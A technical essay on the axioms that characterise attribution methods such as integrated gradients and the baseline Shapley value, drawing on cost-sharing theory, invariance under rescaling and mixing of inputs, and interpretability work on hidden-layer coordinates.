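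Suppose several agents use a shared facility, such as a telephone network. Agent i demands a quantity xᵢ of its own service, and serving everyone costs C(x₁, …, xₙ). A cost-sharing method divides this cost among the agents. If we replace agents with inputs, demands with input values and the cost with the model's output, we get the attribution problem with a baseline of zero. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) traces the axiomatic study of such problems back to Shapley's 1953 work.

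Integrated gradients descends from Aumann–Shapley pricing. This method raises all demands from zero together, in fixed proportions, and charges each agent the marginal cost of its own service along the way. According to *Cost sharing*, a paper on cost functions with kinks, Billera and colleagues used the method in 1978 to set telephone rates. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) found axioms satisfied by both Aumann–Shapley prices and marginal-cost prices, which charge every unit at the marginal cost of the final demand. Requiring the payments to add up to the total cost leaves only Aumann–Shapley. In machine learning, marginal-cost pricing corresponds to gradient times input, so completeness likewise separates it from integrated gradients.

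The result that matters most here comes from Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999. They consider only methods that satisfy the dummy axiom and are additive, which is linearity for unweighted sums. They then study four further axioms:

- *Scale invariance*: the shares stay the same if someone measures a good in kilos instead of tons.
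- *Demand monotonicity*: an agent who demands more, while the others' demands stay the same, never pays less.
- *Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods*: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, everyone pays the same price per unit.
- *Upper bound for homogeneous goods*: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, no agent's share exceeds a certain cap.

Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only method that satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing. The methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the random-order values, which work like the baseline Shapley value but can give some orders of the agents more weight than others. If all orders have equal weight, the result is the Shapley–Shubik method, from which the baseline Shapley value descends.

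The demand monotonicity and upper bound axioms leave serial cost sharing, which raises all demands at the same rate until it has served the smallest one, then continues with the rest. The resulting shares depend on the units used to measure demand. If C = x₁x₂ and the demands are 1 and 3, both rise to 1 at a cost of 1, which the agents split equally. Agent 2 then pays the remaining 2, so the shares are 0.5 and 2.5. If agent 2 counts in tenths of a unit, its demand becomes 30. Both numbers reach 1 when agent 2 has received only a tenth of an original unit, and the shares become 0.05 and 2.95.

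Friedman and Moulin also prove that no other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. An additive method that satisfies dummy and scale invariance therefore violates either demand monotonicity or average-cost pricing. More combinations are possible without additivity. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster 1998) studies the Moulin–Shenker rule, which raises demands at speeds that make every unserved agent's bill grow equally fast. The rule keeps the serial idea and is both scale invariant and demand monotone, but it is not additive because the speeds depend on the cost function.

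### Path methods

Aumann–Shapley pricing and integrated gradients both belong to a family called path methods. Choose a path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and ends at the input when t = 1. The score of input i is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at γ(t)] · γᵢ′(t) dt

At each moment, the method multiplies input i's gradient by the distance the input moves and adds the result to the input's score. Integrated gradients uses a straight path. A path is monotone if each input moves only towards its final value.

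*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) uses the example f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If we draw the path in a unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under it and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each variable ½. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ runs along the bottom and right edges, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

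Path methods are complete because the credits add up to the change in output along the path. They satisfy dummy because an unused input has a gradient of zero, and they are linear if the choice of path does not depend on the model. However, the gradients have to exist. Lerma and Lucas point out that max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives on the line x₁ = x₂, so integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is undefined for it. They prove completeness for functions of bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

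The baseline Shapley value averages over n! paths, each of which moves the inputs one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi relate it to integrated gradients by cutting each input's move into m small steps and treating every step as a separate input. As m grows, random orders of the steps stay closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley value of the steps approaches integrated gradients.

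### Why affine invariance leaves one path to choose

In general, a path method may use a different path for every pair of input and baseline. Affine scale invariance removes this freedom, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take any input x and baseline x′ that differ in every coordinate. Convert each input by Tᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). This is an affine change, and it turns the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones.
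2. By affine scale invariance, A(x, x′, F) = A(**1**, **0**, F∘T⁻¹), where **1** and **0** are the vectors of ones and zeros.
3. The right-hand side uses only the path from **0** to **1**. Call it π. By the chain rule, the gradient of F∘T⁻¹ for input i at π(t) is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient of F at T⁻¹(π(t)).
4. The score of input i is therefore ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at T⁻¹(π(t))] · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · πᵢ′(t) dt. This is the path formula for γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · πᵢ(t).

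So the scores for every input and baseline come from the same path π, stretched and shifted to run from the baseline to the input. In the kiosk example, suppose π(t) = (t, t²). The path from 0°C and no sunshine to 20°C and 10 hours is then (20t, 10t²). In Fahrenheit it is (32 + 36t, 10t²), which passes through the same weather at every t.

Affine scale invariance does not determine π. Integrated gradients satisfies it, but so does a method that always moves temperature first and sunshine second, so singling out the diagonal path requires a further axiom.

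### The original uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they argued for its uniqueness in two steps. They first used Friedman's 2004 theorem from the cost-sharing literature to conclude that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that *preserves symmetry*. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal scores to symmetric inputs that have equal values and equal baselines.

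*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, serving more demand never lowers the cost, and no agent pays a negative share. A network's output can decrease, so attribution methods must allow negative scores, which also allows non-monotone paths. Take f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and follow the path (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, x₁ receives 1 on the second, and x₂ receives −1 on the third. The scores (1, −1) add up to the output change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But every monotone path gives (0, 0) here, and so does every average of monotone paths.

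Even with affine scale invariance added to the other axioms, a method can give a negative score to an input that never lowers the output when raised. *A Rigorous Study* constructs a path that runs once round the unit square and then along the diagonal, and rescales it for every other pair of input and baseline. The resulting method is affine scale invariant, but for x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it gives −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂, although raising either input never lowers the output there.

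The same paper refutes Sundararajan and Najmi's later argument that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce every attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems. A counterexample for a model with one input is the score F(x′) − F(x), which has the wrong sign. It is linear and affine scale invariant, but it assigns negative shares when the cost function is increasing, so the cost-sharing theorems do not apply to it.

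The fix is to add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual values. *A Rigorous Study* proves that a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The result holds for smooth models and extends to networks with ReLU units wherever the relevant integrals exist. The weights may depend on the input and baseline but not on the model.

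Lerma and Lucas found the other gap. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and bend the path in all others. Their own bent path is not always monotone, although they describe it as such. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0.1), for example, the second input starts by dropping below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path on the unit square that is monotone:

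γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If two inputs have equal values and baselines, their exponents are equal and they move together along the path. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), the path is (t, ½t^¼). The scores are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. The unequal scores don't violate the symmetry axiom, because the two input values differ.

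Affine scale invariance does rule this method out, because changing a unit changes the scores. If we record x₂ in half-units, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes x₁x₂/2. The path is now straight, and both scores become 0.25.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires two symmetric inputs to swap scores when they swap values and baselines. This is not enough either, because a method can satisfy it and still detour through (2, 0) on the way from (1, 0) to (2, 1), as long as it takes the mirror-image detour from (0, 1) to (1, 2) and uses straight lines everywhere else.

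### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove in Theorem 8 that any monotone path method that preserves symmetry and is affine scale invariant must be integrated gradients. The theorem covers smooth functions and networks built from smooth layers and ReLUs, wherever integrated gradients is defined. The proof starts with the path from all zeros to all ones, where every input has the same value and baseline, so symmetry applies to every pair of inputs.

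Suppose that inputs i and j do not move together along this path. Then one of them, say i, is larger than the other for some stretch of time. Take the longest such stretch, so that the two are equal at its start, with value a, and at its end, with value b. Define F as the product xᵢxⱼ, held constant at a² when the product is below a² and at b² when it is above b². Swapping i and j does not change F, and the output changes only during the chosen stretch. While it changes, the gradient for i is xⱼ, the smaller number, and the gradient for j is xᵢ, the larger one. If the two had moved together, each would have received an attribution of (b² − a²)/2. Instead, i receives less and j receives more, which violates symmetry.

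All inputs must therefore move together from **0** to **1**, along the diagonal. Affine scale invariance implies that the path between any other baseline and input is also a straight line. An input that equals its baseline stays fixed along a monotone path, so it scores zero, as under integrated gradients.

Without assuming a path, Theorem 9 characterizes integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and *proportionality*. Proportionality, also called average-cost pricing, requires the scores to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The proof converts the baseline to zeros and the input to ones, then adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing. It applies the theorem of Friedman and Moulin to the result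 and uses linearity to subtract the added function's scores.

Two further characterisations in the paper do without affine scale invariance.

| What singles out integrated gradients | What else the theorem assumes | Assumes affine scale invariance? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry (Theorem 8) | a single monotone path | yes |
| Proportionality (Theorem 9) | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | yes |
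| Symmetric monotonicity (Theorems 10 and 11) | linearity, completeness, dummy | no |
| Credit in proportion to exponents (Theorem 12) | continuity under Taylor approximation | no |

*Symmetric monotonicity* constrains the score per unit moved from the baseline, φᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If one degree of temperature never adds more to one model's output than one hour of sunshine adds to another's, then temperature's score per degree in the first model must not exceed sunshine's score per hour in the second. An input that has not moved from its baseline must score zero. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small finite changes instead of derivatives.

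Theorem 12 identifies integrated gradients partly by how it divides products of powers among the inputs. Suppose f = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂) and both inputs are 2 above their baselines, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, because 100 of the 101 factors are (x₁ − x′₁), while the baseline Shapley value gives half to each input. If a method divides every such product in proportion to its exponents, and its scores for a function's Taylor polynomials converge to its scores for the function, then it is integrated gradients. The theorem covers only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point.

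These last two sets of axioms imply affine scale invariance, since integrated gradients has it. Under the rule for exponents, each score is a fixed fraction of an output. Converting the input and baseline to a new unit changes neither the output nor the exponents, so the scores stay the same.

### The conflict with demand monotonicity

By Friedman and Moulin's theorem, integrated gradients has to violate demand monotonicity, and a small example shows how. Suppose a worker makes an item in two stages and can do x₁ items an hour at the first stage and x₂ at the second. An item takes 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ hours, so the hourly output is

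f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose both inputs have a baseline of zero, where f = 0, and x₁ rises from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1.

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, x₁ | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Integrated gradients, x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Baseline Shapley value, x₁ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Baseline Shapley value, x₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The gradient for x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so it is constant along any straight line from zero. It is 1/4 at (1, 1) and 1/16 at (3, 1), so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/16 = 0.1875 at (3, 1). The second stage gets most of the credit because it is slower along the whole line to (3, 1). The baseline Shapley value gives each input half the output, because either speed alone produces nothing.

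The first stage got faster, total output rose, and integrated gradients lowered the first stage's score. With min(x₁, x₂) the effect is starker. If x₂ = 1 and x₁ rises from 0.5 to 3, the integrated gradients score of x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0, while its baseline Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this function at (5, 1), but the formula gives ½ to each.)

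In cost sharing, a violation of demand monotonicity gives agents a reason to inflate their demands, since asking for more can reduce their bill. Attribution involves no such incentive, but violations still matter because people compare scores across cases. Suppose the output of a bank's model always rises with income, and two applicants differ only in income. If the richer applicant gets a lower attribution score for income, a loan officer could easily conclude that the model penalises income above some level. The baseline Shapley value is safer for such comparisons. Integrated gradients suits someone who wants to know which input limited the output along the path from the baseline.

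### How much a uniqueness theorem settles

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies a given set of axioms. It gives no reason to accept those axioms, and it takes the baseline as given. Theorem 8 also relies heavily on requiring a single path. Any weighted average of integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value is complete, linear and affine scale invariant, preserves symmetry, and satisfies dummy and non-decreasing positivity, so infinitely many methods meet all the theorem's other conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the single path by the fact that it takes little compute, which is a good practical reason but has no bearing on whether the scores are right.

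The theorem also assumes that the path does not depend on the model, so it does not cover Guided IG, the variant whose path follows the model's gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) argues that the method preserves symmetry, because two symmetric inputs get equal scores if they stay equal all along the path. But Guided IG, like the Moulin–Shenker rule, is not guaranteed to be linear, since two models and their sum may each have a different path.

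Theorem 9 depends mainly on proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that, at first glance, this axiom suits shared costs better than model inputs. If several people put dollars into one fund and the return depends only on the total, paying each in proportion to their contribution seems fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the principle fits less well when investors contribute different kinds of things, and most models have inputs of different kinds.

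Proportionality becomes a much stronger demand when joined to affine scale invariance, because it then applies to inputs in different units, such as degrees and hours, as well as to inputs in the same unit, such as dollars. Suppose the kiosk's sales depend only on 3C + 2h. If we measure temperature in thirds of a degree and sunshine in half hours, the model depends on a plain sum, so proportionality applies. Temperature and sunshine must then share the credit in the ratio 60 to 20, whatever function of 3C + 2h the model computes.

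This can reasonably be defended. In a model that uses only 3C + 2h, two degrees of warmth and three hours of sunshine are interchangeable, so for that function they are quantities of the same kind. Suppose the kiosk stocks only 70 ice creams, so sales are the smaller of 3C + 2h and 70. On the day in question, demand is 80 and the kiosk loses 10 sales. Integrated gradients gives 52.5 to temperature and 17.5 to sunshine, dividing the loss in proportion to their contributions to demand. The baseline Shapley value gives 55 and 15, taking 5 from each.

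If the loss is divided equally, the scores depend on how finely the inputs are divided. If the model received temperature as two inputs that contribute 30 each, the Shapley method would split the lost sales three ways, and sunshine's score would rise from 15 to 16.7 although nothing about sunshine had changed. Under integrated gradients, it would stay at 17.5. Economists have used the same idea. Sprumont characterised Aumann–Shapley pricing in 2005 by what happens when agents merge or split, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention in their literature survey.

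Sundararajan and Najmi also offer the defence that proportionality forces a smooth transition from baseline to input. With a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates an image classifier on dimmer versions of the picture, while the baseline Shapley value evaluates it on mixtures of black and original pixels, which they find less realistic. But this advantage depends on the type of input. If an input records whether a patient smokes, as 0 or 1, the straight line from baseline to input consists almost entirely of values that no patient has, and the model's gradients there may have little to do with its outputs for real patients. Integrated gradients does not apply to models built from decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another, whereas the baseline Shapley value needs only the outputs.

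## Invariance to nonlinear rescaling and to mixing of inputs

Affine scale invariance covers changes of unit and zero point, but some scales are related nonlinearly. Acousticians, for example, describe sound either by its pressure or in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the pressure to a fixed reference pressure. Each number determines the other, so choosing between them is a convention, much like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

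Integrated gradients can give different attributions after this change of scale. Suppose a council rates a noise nuisance as f = (L − 40)·h, where L is the level in decibels and h is the duration in hours. One hour at 80 decibels gets a rating of 40. With a baseline of 40 decibels and zero hours, integrated gradients attributes 20 to the level and 20 to the duration. If the model instead takes pressure as input and converts it to decibels itself, the path runs in a straight line from the baseline pressure to 100 times that pressure. The level is already 74 decibels halfway along, so the sound is loud for most of the path. Duration now gets 31.7 and pressure gets 8.3. A baseline of complete silence can also cause problems, because its pressure is zero, which has no finite value in decibels.

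### Sprumont's ordinality axiom

Economists met the same problem when dividing costs. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed the axiom of ordinality, which requires cost shares to stay the same under essentially every increasing transformation of the measuring scales. Koster reports the argument that redefining a scale only describes the same problem differently, so what an agent pays should not depend on the conventions for measuring its demand. This is also the usual argument for why switching from kilos to tons should not matter, and it does not require the two scales to be linearly related.

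Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, restate the definition. For each good i, let hᵢ be an increasing, continuously differentiable function that maps the non-negative numbers onto themselves. Replace the demands q and the cost function C by q* and C*, where

qᵢ = hᵢ(q*ᵢ) and C*(t) = C(h₁(t₁), …, hₙ(tₙ))

A method is ordinal if it gives the same shares for (q*, C*) as for (q, C). Every hᵢ maps 0 to 0, so the implicit baseline of zero needs no conversion. In attribution, one also has to convert the baseline.

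Wang and Zhu take an example from Sprumont in which the cost of travelling from two places is t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂ and both distances are 1. Aumann–Shapley pricing, the precursor of integrated gradients, charges 5/3 to the first place and 4/3 to the second. Measuring the second demand by travel time instead of distance changes the cost formula to t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂. Both demands are still 1 and the total cost is still 3, but each place's share is now 3/2.

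| Cost-sharing rule | Unaffected by units | Ordinal | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Moulin's serial rule | no | no | yes |
| Aumann–Shapley | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley–Shubik | yes | yes | yes |
| Moulin–Shenker | yes | yes | no |
| Axial serial rule | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinally proportional rule | yes | yes | no |

Téjédo and Truchon (2001) explain in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts* that Sprumont's axial serial rule ranks agents by what it would cost to serve each alone, then scales the larger demands down until these costs match. Because the rule compares costs instead of quantities, the scales used to measure the quantities don't affect the result.

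The Shapley–Shubik rule is the only one in the table that is both ordinal and additive, and Sprumont axiomatises it using ordinality. It applies the Shapley formula to the cost of meeting each group of agents' demands in full, with all other demands set to zero. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) treats the baseline Shapley value as equivalent to this rule, so the baseline Shapley value is ordinal too.

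### A test case

For f = x₁²·x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the gradients along the straight line x₁ = x₂ = t are 2t² and t², so integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. If the first input is instead u = x₁², the model becomes u·x₂ and the input is still (1, 1). Both gradients along the line u = x₂ = t are then t, so each input gets 1/2.

| Method | x₁ and x₂ as inputs | u = x₁² and x₂ as inputs |
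|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The integrated gradients scores change because a straight line in u and x₂ is the curve x₁ = √t, x₂ = t in the original inputs. An analyst can obtain almost any score by choosing the rescaling. With u = x₁ᵖ as the input, integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 2/(2 + p), which is 0.1 when p = 18.

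Nonlinear rescaling changes the scores only when it bends one input's scale relative to the other's. If the analyst squares both inputs, the path still runs along x₁ = x₂ and the scores stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Image files store brightness roughly as light intensity to the power 1/2.2, which is also a nonlinear rescaling. With a black baseline, the path dims every pixel by a common factor whether pixels hold stored brightness or light intensity, so it passes through the same pictures and gives the same scores. With a grey baseline, the pictures along the path depend on the encoding, and so do the scores.

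The baseline Shapley value gives each input ½ in both columns because the output is 1 when both inputs are switched on and 0 otherwise. This method and occlusion evaluate the function only at points that mix input values with baseline values. As with a change of unit, any invertible rescaling of single inputs maps these points to the corresponding rescaled points, so the scores stay the same.

The rescaling need not be increasing, or even continuous. If a model takes the day of the week as a number from 1 to 7, reassigning the numbers in any order and rewriting the model to match does not change the baseline Shapley values.

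### SAGE and mutual information

SAGE, the dataset-level score, is invariant to invertible rescaling for a different reason. Covert and colleagues define the model's prediction from a subset of inputs as the average output given their values, E[f(X) | X_S]. A gene count determines its logarithm and vice versa, so this average is the same on either scale, and so are the prediction errors and the SAGE scores.

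In practice, their algorithm draws the missing inputs from their separate distributions, which ignores correlations between inputs. This version is also invariant, because rescaling each drawn value and then undoing the rescaling inside the model doesn't change the scores. The two versions differ if a dataset contains both the count and its logarithm. The exact definition gives them equal scores even if the model uses only one of them, whereas the practical version gives the unused one a score of zero.

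With a cross-entropy loss and the best possible model, Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE score is a weighted average of conditional mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the target from learning one input when others are already known. Mutual information itself is

I(X; Y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) · log[p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))] dx dy

The appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* explains why a smooth invertible change of X does not change the mutual information. Stretching the scale of X multiplies the densities p(x, y) and p(x) by the same factor at each point. This factor cancels inside the logarithm, and the change in dx offsets it outside. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the result for continuous one-to-one mappings, without needing densities. Both results apply to the true mutual information, but an estimate from a finite sample can still change if the estimator relies on distances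 between data points.

### What an ordinal score leaves out

The main objection to ordinality is that it discards how strongly the function responds between the baseline and the input. For example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ is x₁·x₂ with the first input rescaled, so every ordinal method must give the two functions the same scores at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Cutting x₂ by 10% lowers either function by 10%, but cutting x₁ by 10% lowers x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ by more than 99.99%. Integrated gradients gives x₁ nearly all the credit for x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, whereas the baseline Shapley value splits it equally. The greater sensitivity to x₁ matters to someone deciding which input to control more tightly.

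A defender of ordinality can reply that "a 10% cut" assumes a scale. On the scale u = x₁¹⁰⁰, cutting x₁ by 10% removes almost all of u, and the output falls in proportion to u. So the steepness of the function depends partly on the scale.

This reply is right, but some scales are still better than others. If x₁ is a dose and doctors adjust doses in milligrams, equal steps in milligrams matter to them, so a score that uses those steps is informative. If x₁ is a customer's satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, the numbers may be meaningful only in their order, in which case a score should not depend on whether the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Ordinality seems a reasonable demand for such ratings. For other inputs, affine scale invariance is enough if the analyst names the scale and has a reason for choosing it.

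The dispute concerns only inputs that interact. When a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, integrated gradients gives each input the change in its own term, and rescaling the inputs does not affect that change.

Wang and Zhu note that no additive method satisfying the dummy axiom can be both ordinal and proportional, because Friedman and Moulin's theorem leaves Aumann–Shapley as the only candidate, and it isn't ordinal. Feng and colleagues describe proportionality as desirable in computer vision, so people who explain image classifiers have some reason to choose it over ordinality.

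Another way to get invariance to rescaling is to give up additivity. Wang and Zhu extend Sprumont's ordinally proportional rule from two agents to any number. The rule rescales the goods so that each has a marginal cost of 1 all the way from zero to the final demands, then charges everyone the same price per unit on those scales. In the travel example it charges each place 3/2, whether the second demand is a distance or a time.

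The rule does not transfer easily to neural networks. Wang and Zhu prove that suitable scales exist and are unique when, among other conditions, marginal costs stay above some positive number, but a network's gradients can be zero or negative. Uniqueness already fails for the test case x₁²·x₂, because its gradients vanish at the baseline. For any positive a and b that add up to 1, the path x₁ = s^(a/2), x₂ = s^b meets the rule's condition and gives a to the first input and b to the second, so the rule allows every such split.

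### Mixing the inputs

The changes so far have kept each input separate. A more drastic change replaces the inputs with combinations of them, such as their sum and difference. Few people would regard this as a mere convention for temperature and sunshine, but the case for doing so is stronger inside a neural network. Researchers who study how networks compute often attribute an output, or a value in a later layer, to the numbers in a hidden layer, called activations. These form a vector, which one can describe with any set of axes. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short 2024 post from an AI safety organisation, argues that hidden layers have no obviously privileged axes, so any structure that matters to the computation should not depend on which axes one chooses.

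There are exceptions, such as the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so gives the units' axes a special role at that point in the network.

Let z = Mx be the new coordinates, where M is any invertible matrix, and let g(z) = f(M⁻¹z) be the rewritten model. Write d for the displacement x − x′ and ∇f for the column of gradients. The displacement becomes Md and the gradient becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀ∇f. Multiplying them term by term and adding up gives

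((M⁻¹)ᵀ∇f)ᵀ · Md = ∇fᵀ · M⁻¹M · d = ∇fᵀ · d

The sum of gradient times displacement is therefore the same in all coordinates, but the separate terms can differ. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, the terms are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The function becomes (4z₁ − 2z₂)/√2, the input becomes (3/√2, 1/√2), and the terms become 6 and −1, which also add up to 5.

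Mutual information behaves similarly. Suppose Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is independent of both, with X₁ and X₂ following the same normal distribution. X₂ then contains no information about Y. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, the two new coordinates contain equal amounts of information about Y. The information the pair contains about Y stays the same because the rotation is invertible.

We can't simply require the separate scores to stay the same, because z₁ is a different quantity from x₁, not x₁ in another unit. An axiom for mixing has to specify how scores for different quantities should be related.

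### Apollo Research's coordinate-consistency axiom

Apollo Research proposes such an axiom. If the axes of a layer are rotated so that the activation vector, measured from the baseline, lies along the first axis, every other coordinate is zero. The axiom requires the first coordinate to receive all of the attribution and the others none. On this view, the other directions cannot have influenced anything because they are not active.

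*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a paper from the same project, uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. The stated reason is that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all of implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and consistency under coordinate transformations.

The proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem that the first four axioms leave only weighted averages of monotone path methods. (For neural networks, this step also needs non-decreasing positivity.) It then constructs a function that penalises every path except the straight line. In simplified form, with z₁ along the displacement and z₂, …, zₙ at right angles to it, the function is

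F = z₁ · exp(−r²), where r² = z₂² + … + zₙ²

Here r is the distance from the straight line between baseline and input. On that line r is always zero, so z₁ gets everything. On any other path, the z₁ direction gets the integral of exp(−r²) as z₁ increases, and the perpendicular directions together get what is left:

∫ (1 − exp(−r²)) dz₁

Along a monotone path, z₁ never decreases, so this is positive unless the path stays on the line. Positive amounts can't cancel in a weighted average, so the straight line must have all the weight.

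The baseline Shapley value satisfies the axiom as worded, although the axiom seems to rule it out because it averages over paths that move one input at a time. After the rotation that the axiom specifies, each of the coordinates z₂ to zₙ has the same value in the input and the baseline. If one recomputes the Shapley value in the new coordinates, switching z₂ to zₙ changes nothing, so they score zero, and by completeness z₁ gets f(x) − f(x′). Occlusion satisfies the axiom in the same way. So does every monotone path method if one redraws its path in the new coordinates, since a monotone path never moves a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value.

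The proof reaches its conclusion because it fixes the paths in the original coordinates, maps those same curves to the new coordinates, and computes the scores there, instead of drawing new paths. The difference is easy to see with F = z₁ · exp(−z₂²), an input of x = (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, where the total is √2, or about 1.41.

| Baseline Shapley value | Score along the displacement | Score at right angles |
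|---|---|---|
| Paths carried over from x₁ and x₂ | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| Recomputed in z₁ and z₂ | 1.41 | 0 |

The uniqueness claim therefore needs a stronger axiom, which requires the path to be the same curve in the layer's space whatever axes describe it. For a method with a single path, this axiom leads to integrated gradients by a shorter argument. Reflecting the space across the straight line from baseline to input is an orthogonal change of coordinates that leaves both endpoints in place, so the rule must choose the same path before and after. But the reflection moves every point that is not on the line, so the path must stay on the line. An average over a path and its mirror image would also be unchanged by the reflection, and Apollo Research's function is useful for excluding such averages.

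Affine scale invariance alone leaves the shape of the path open, but allowing rotations as well makes it straight.

The stronger axiom is plausible for hidden layers. Integrated gradients uses the same average gradient vector for all axes, so the scores in any linear coordinates can be calculated from it without running the network again. The baseline Shapley value runs the network on different activations for each choice of axes. In the example, it evaluates F at (1, 0) and (0, 1) when the axes are x₁ and x₂, but only at the input and the baseline when they are z₁ and z₂. Apollo Research warns that coordinate-dependent methods can move activations outside the region where they normally lie. There is much less reason to accept the axiom for inputs such as temperature and sunshine, where each axis means something.

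Coordinate consistency also makes the scores for a single prediction not very informative, because one can always choose axes that give all the credit to the direction of the activation vector itself. In the discussion below the post, a member of the project acknowledges that this would turn every activation vector into its own feature, but says that finding real features requires many data points and a small set of directions that the network reuses. Apollo Research therefore combines the scores over a dataset by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

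### Changing the measure of distance with the coordinates

A gradient depends on the scale because it divides a change in output by a distance, which depends on the coordinates. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, replace this distance with one based on the network's own predictions. Two inputs are close if the network gives them similar class probabilities, regardless of the coordinates used to describe them.

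Their influence measure applies to a small perturbation ω of the inputs, the weights or both. It is the squared change in some objective f, such as the loss, divided by the squared distance, for the direction that makes the ratio largest. If P(y) is the predicted probability of class y, the matrix that defines distance is

G = Σ P(y) · ∇log P(y) · ∇log P(y)ᵀ, summed over the classes

and the influence is

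FI = ∇fᵀ · G⁻¹ · ∇f

There are usually far fewer classes than perturbed values, so some perturbation directions do not change the probabilities and G has no inverse. Shu and Zhu therefore use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions.

Suppose we describe the perturbation ω in other coordinates φ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of ω with respect to φ. The gradient becomes Jᵀ∇f and G becomes JᵀGJ, so the factors of J cancel in the ratio. Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, including nonlinear rescaling and mixing of inputs. The square root of the sum of squared gradients, another common measure of sensitivity, falls by a factor of k when all the perturbed quantities are multiplied by k.

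The measure is never negative and its values don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), so it doesn't divide the output among the inputs. A pixel's score comes from perturbing that pixel alone. Any smooth rescaling of the pixel leaves the score unchanged, but mixing the pixel with its neighbours produces a different perturbation with its own score.

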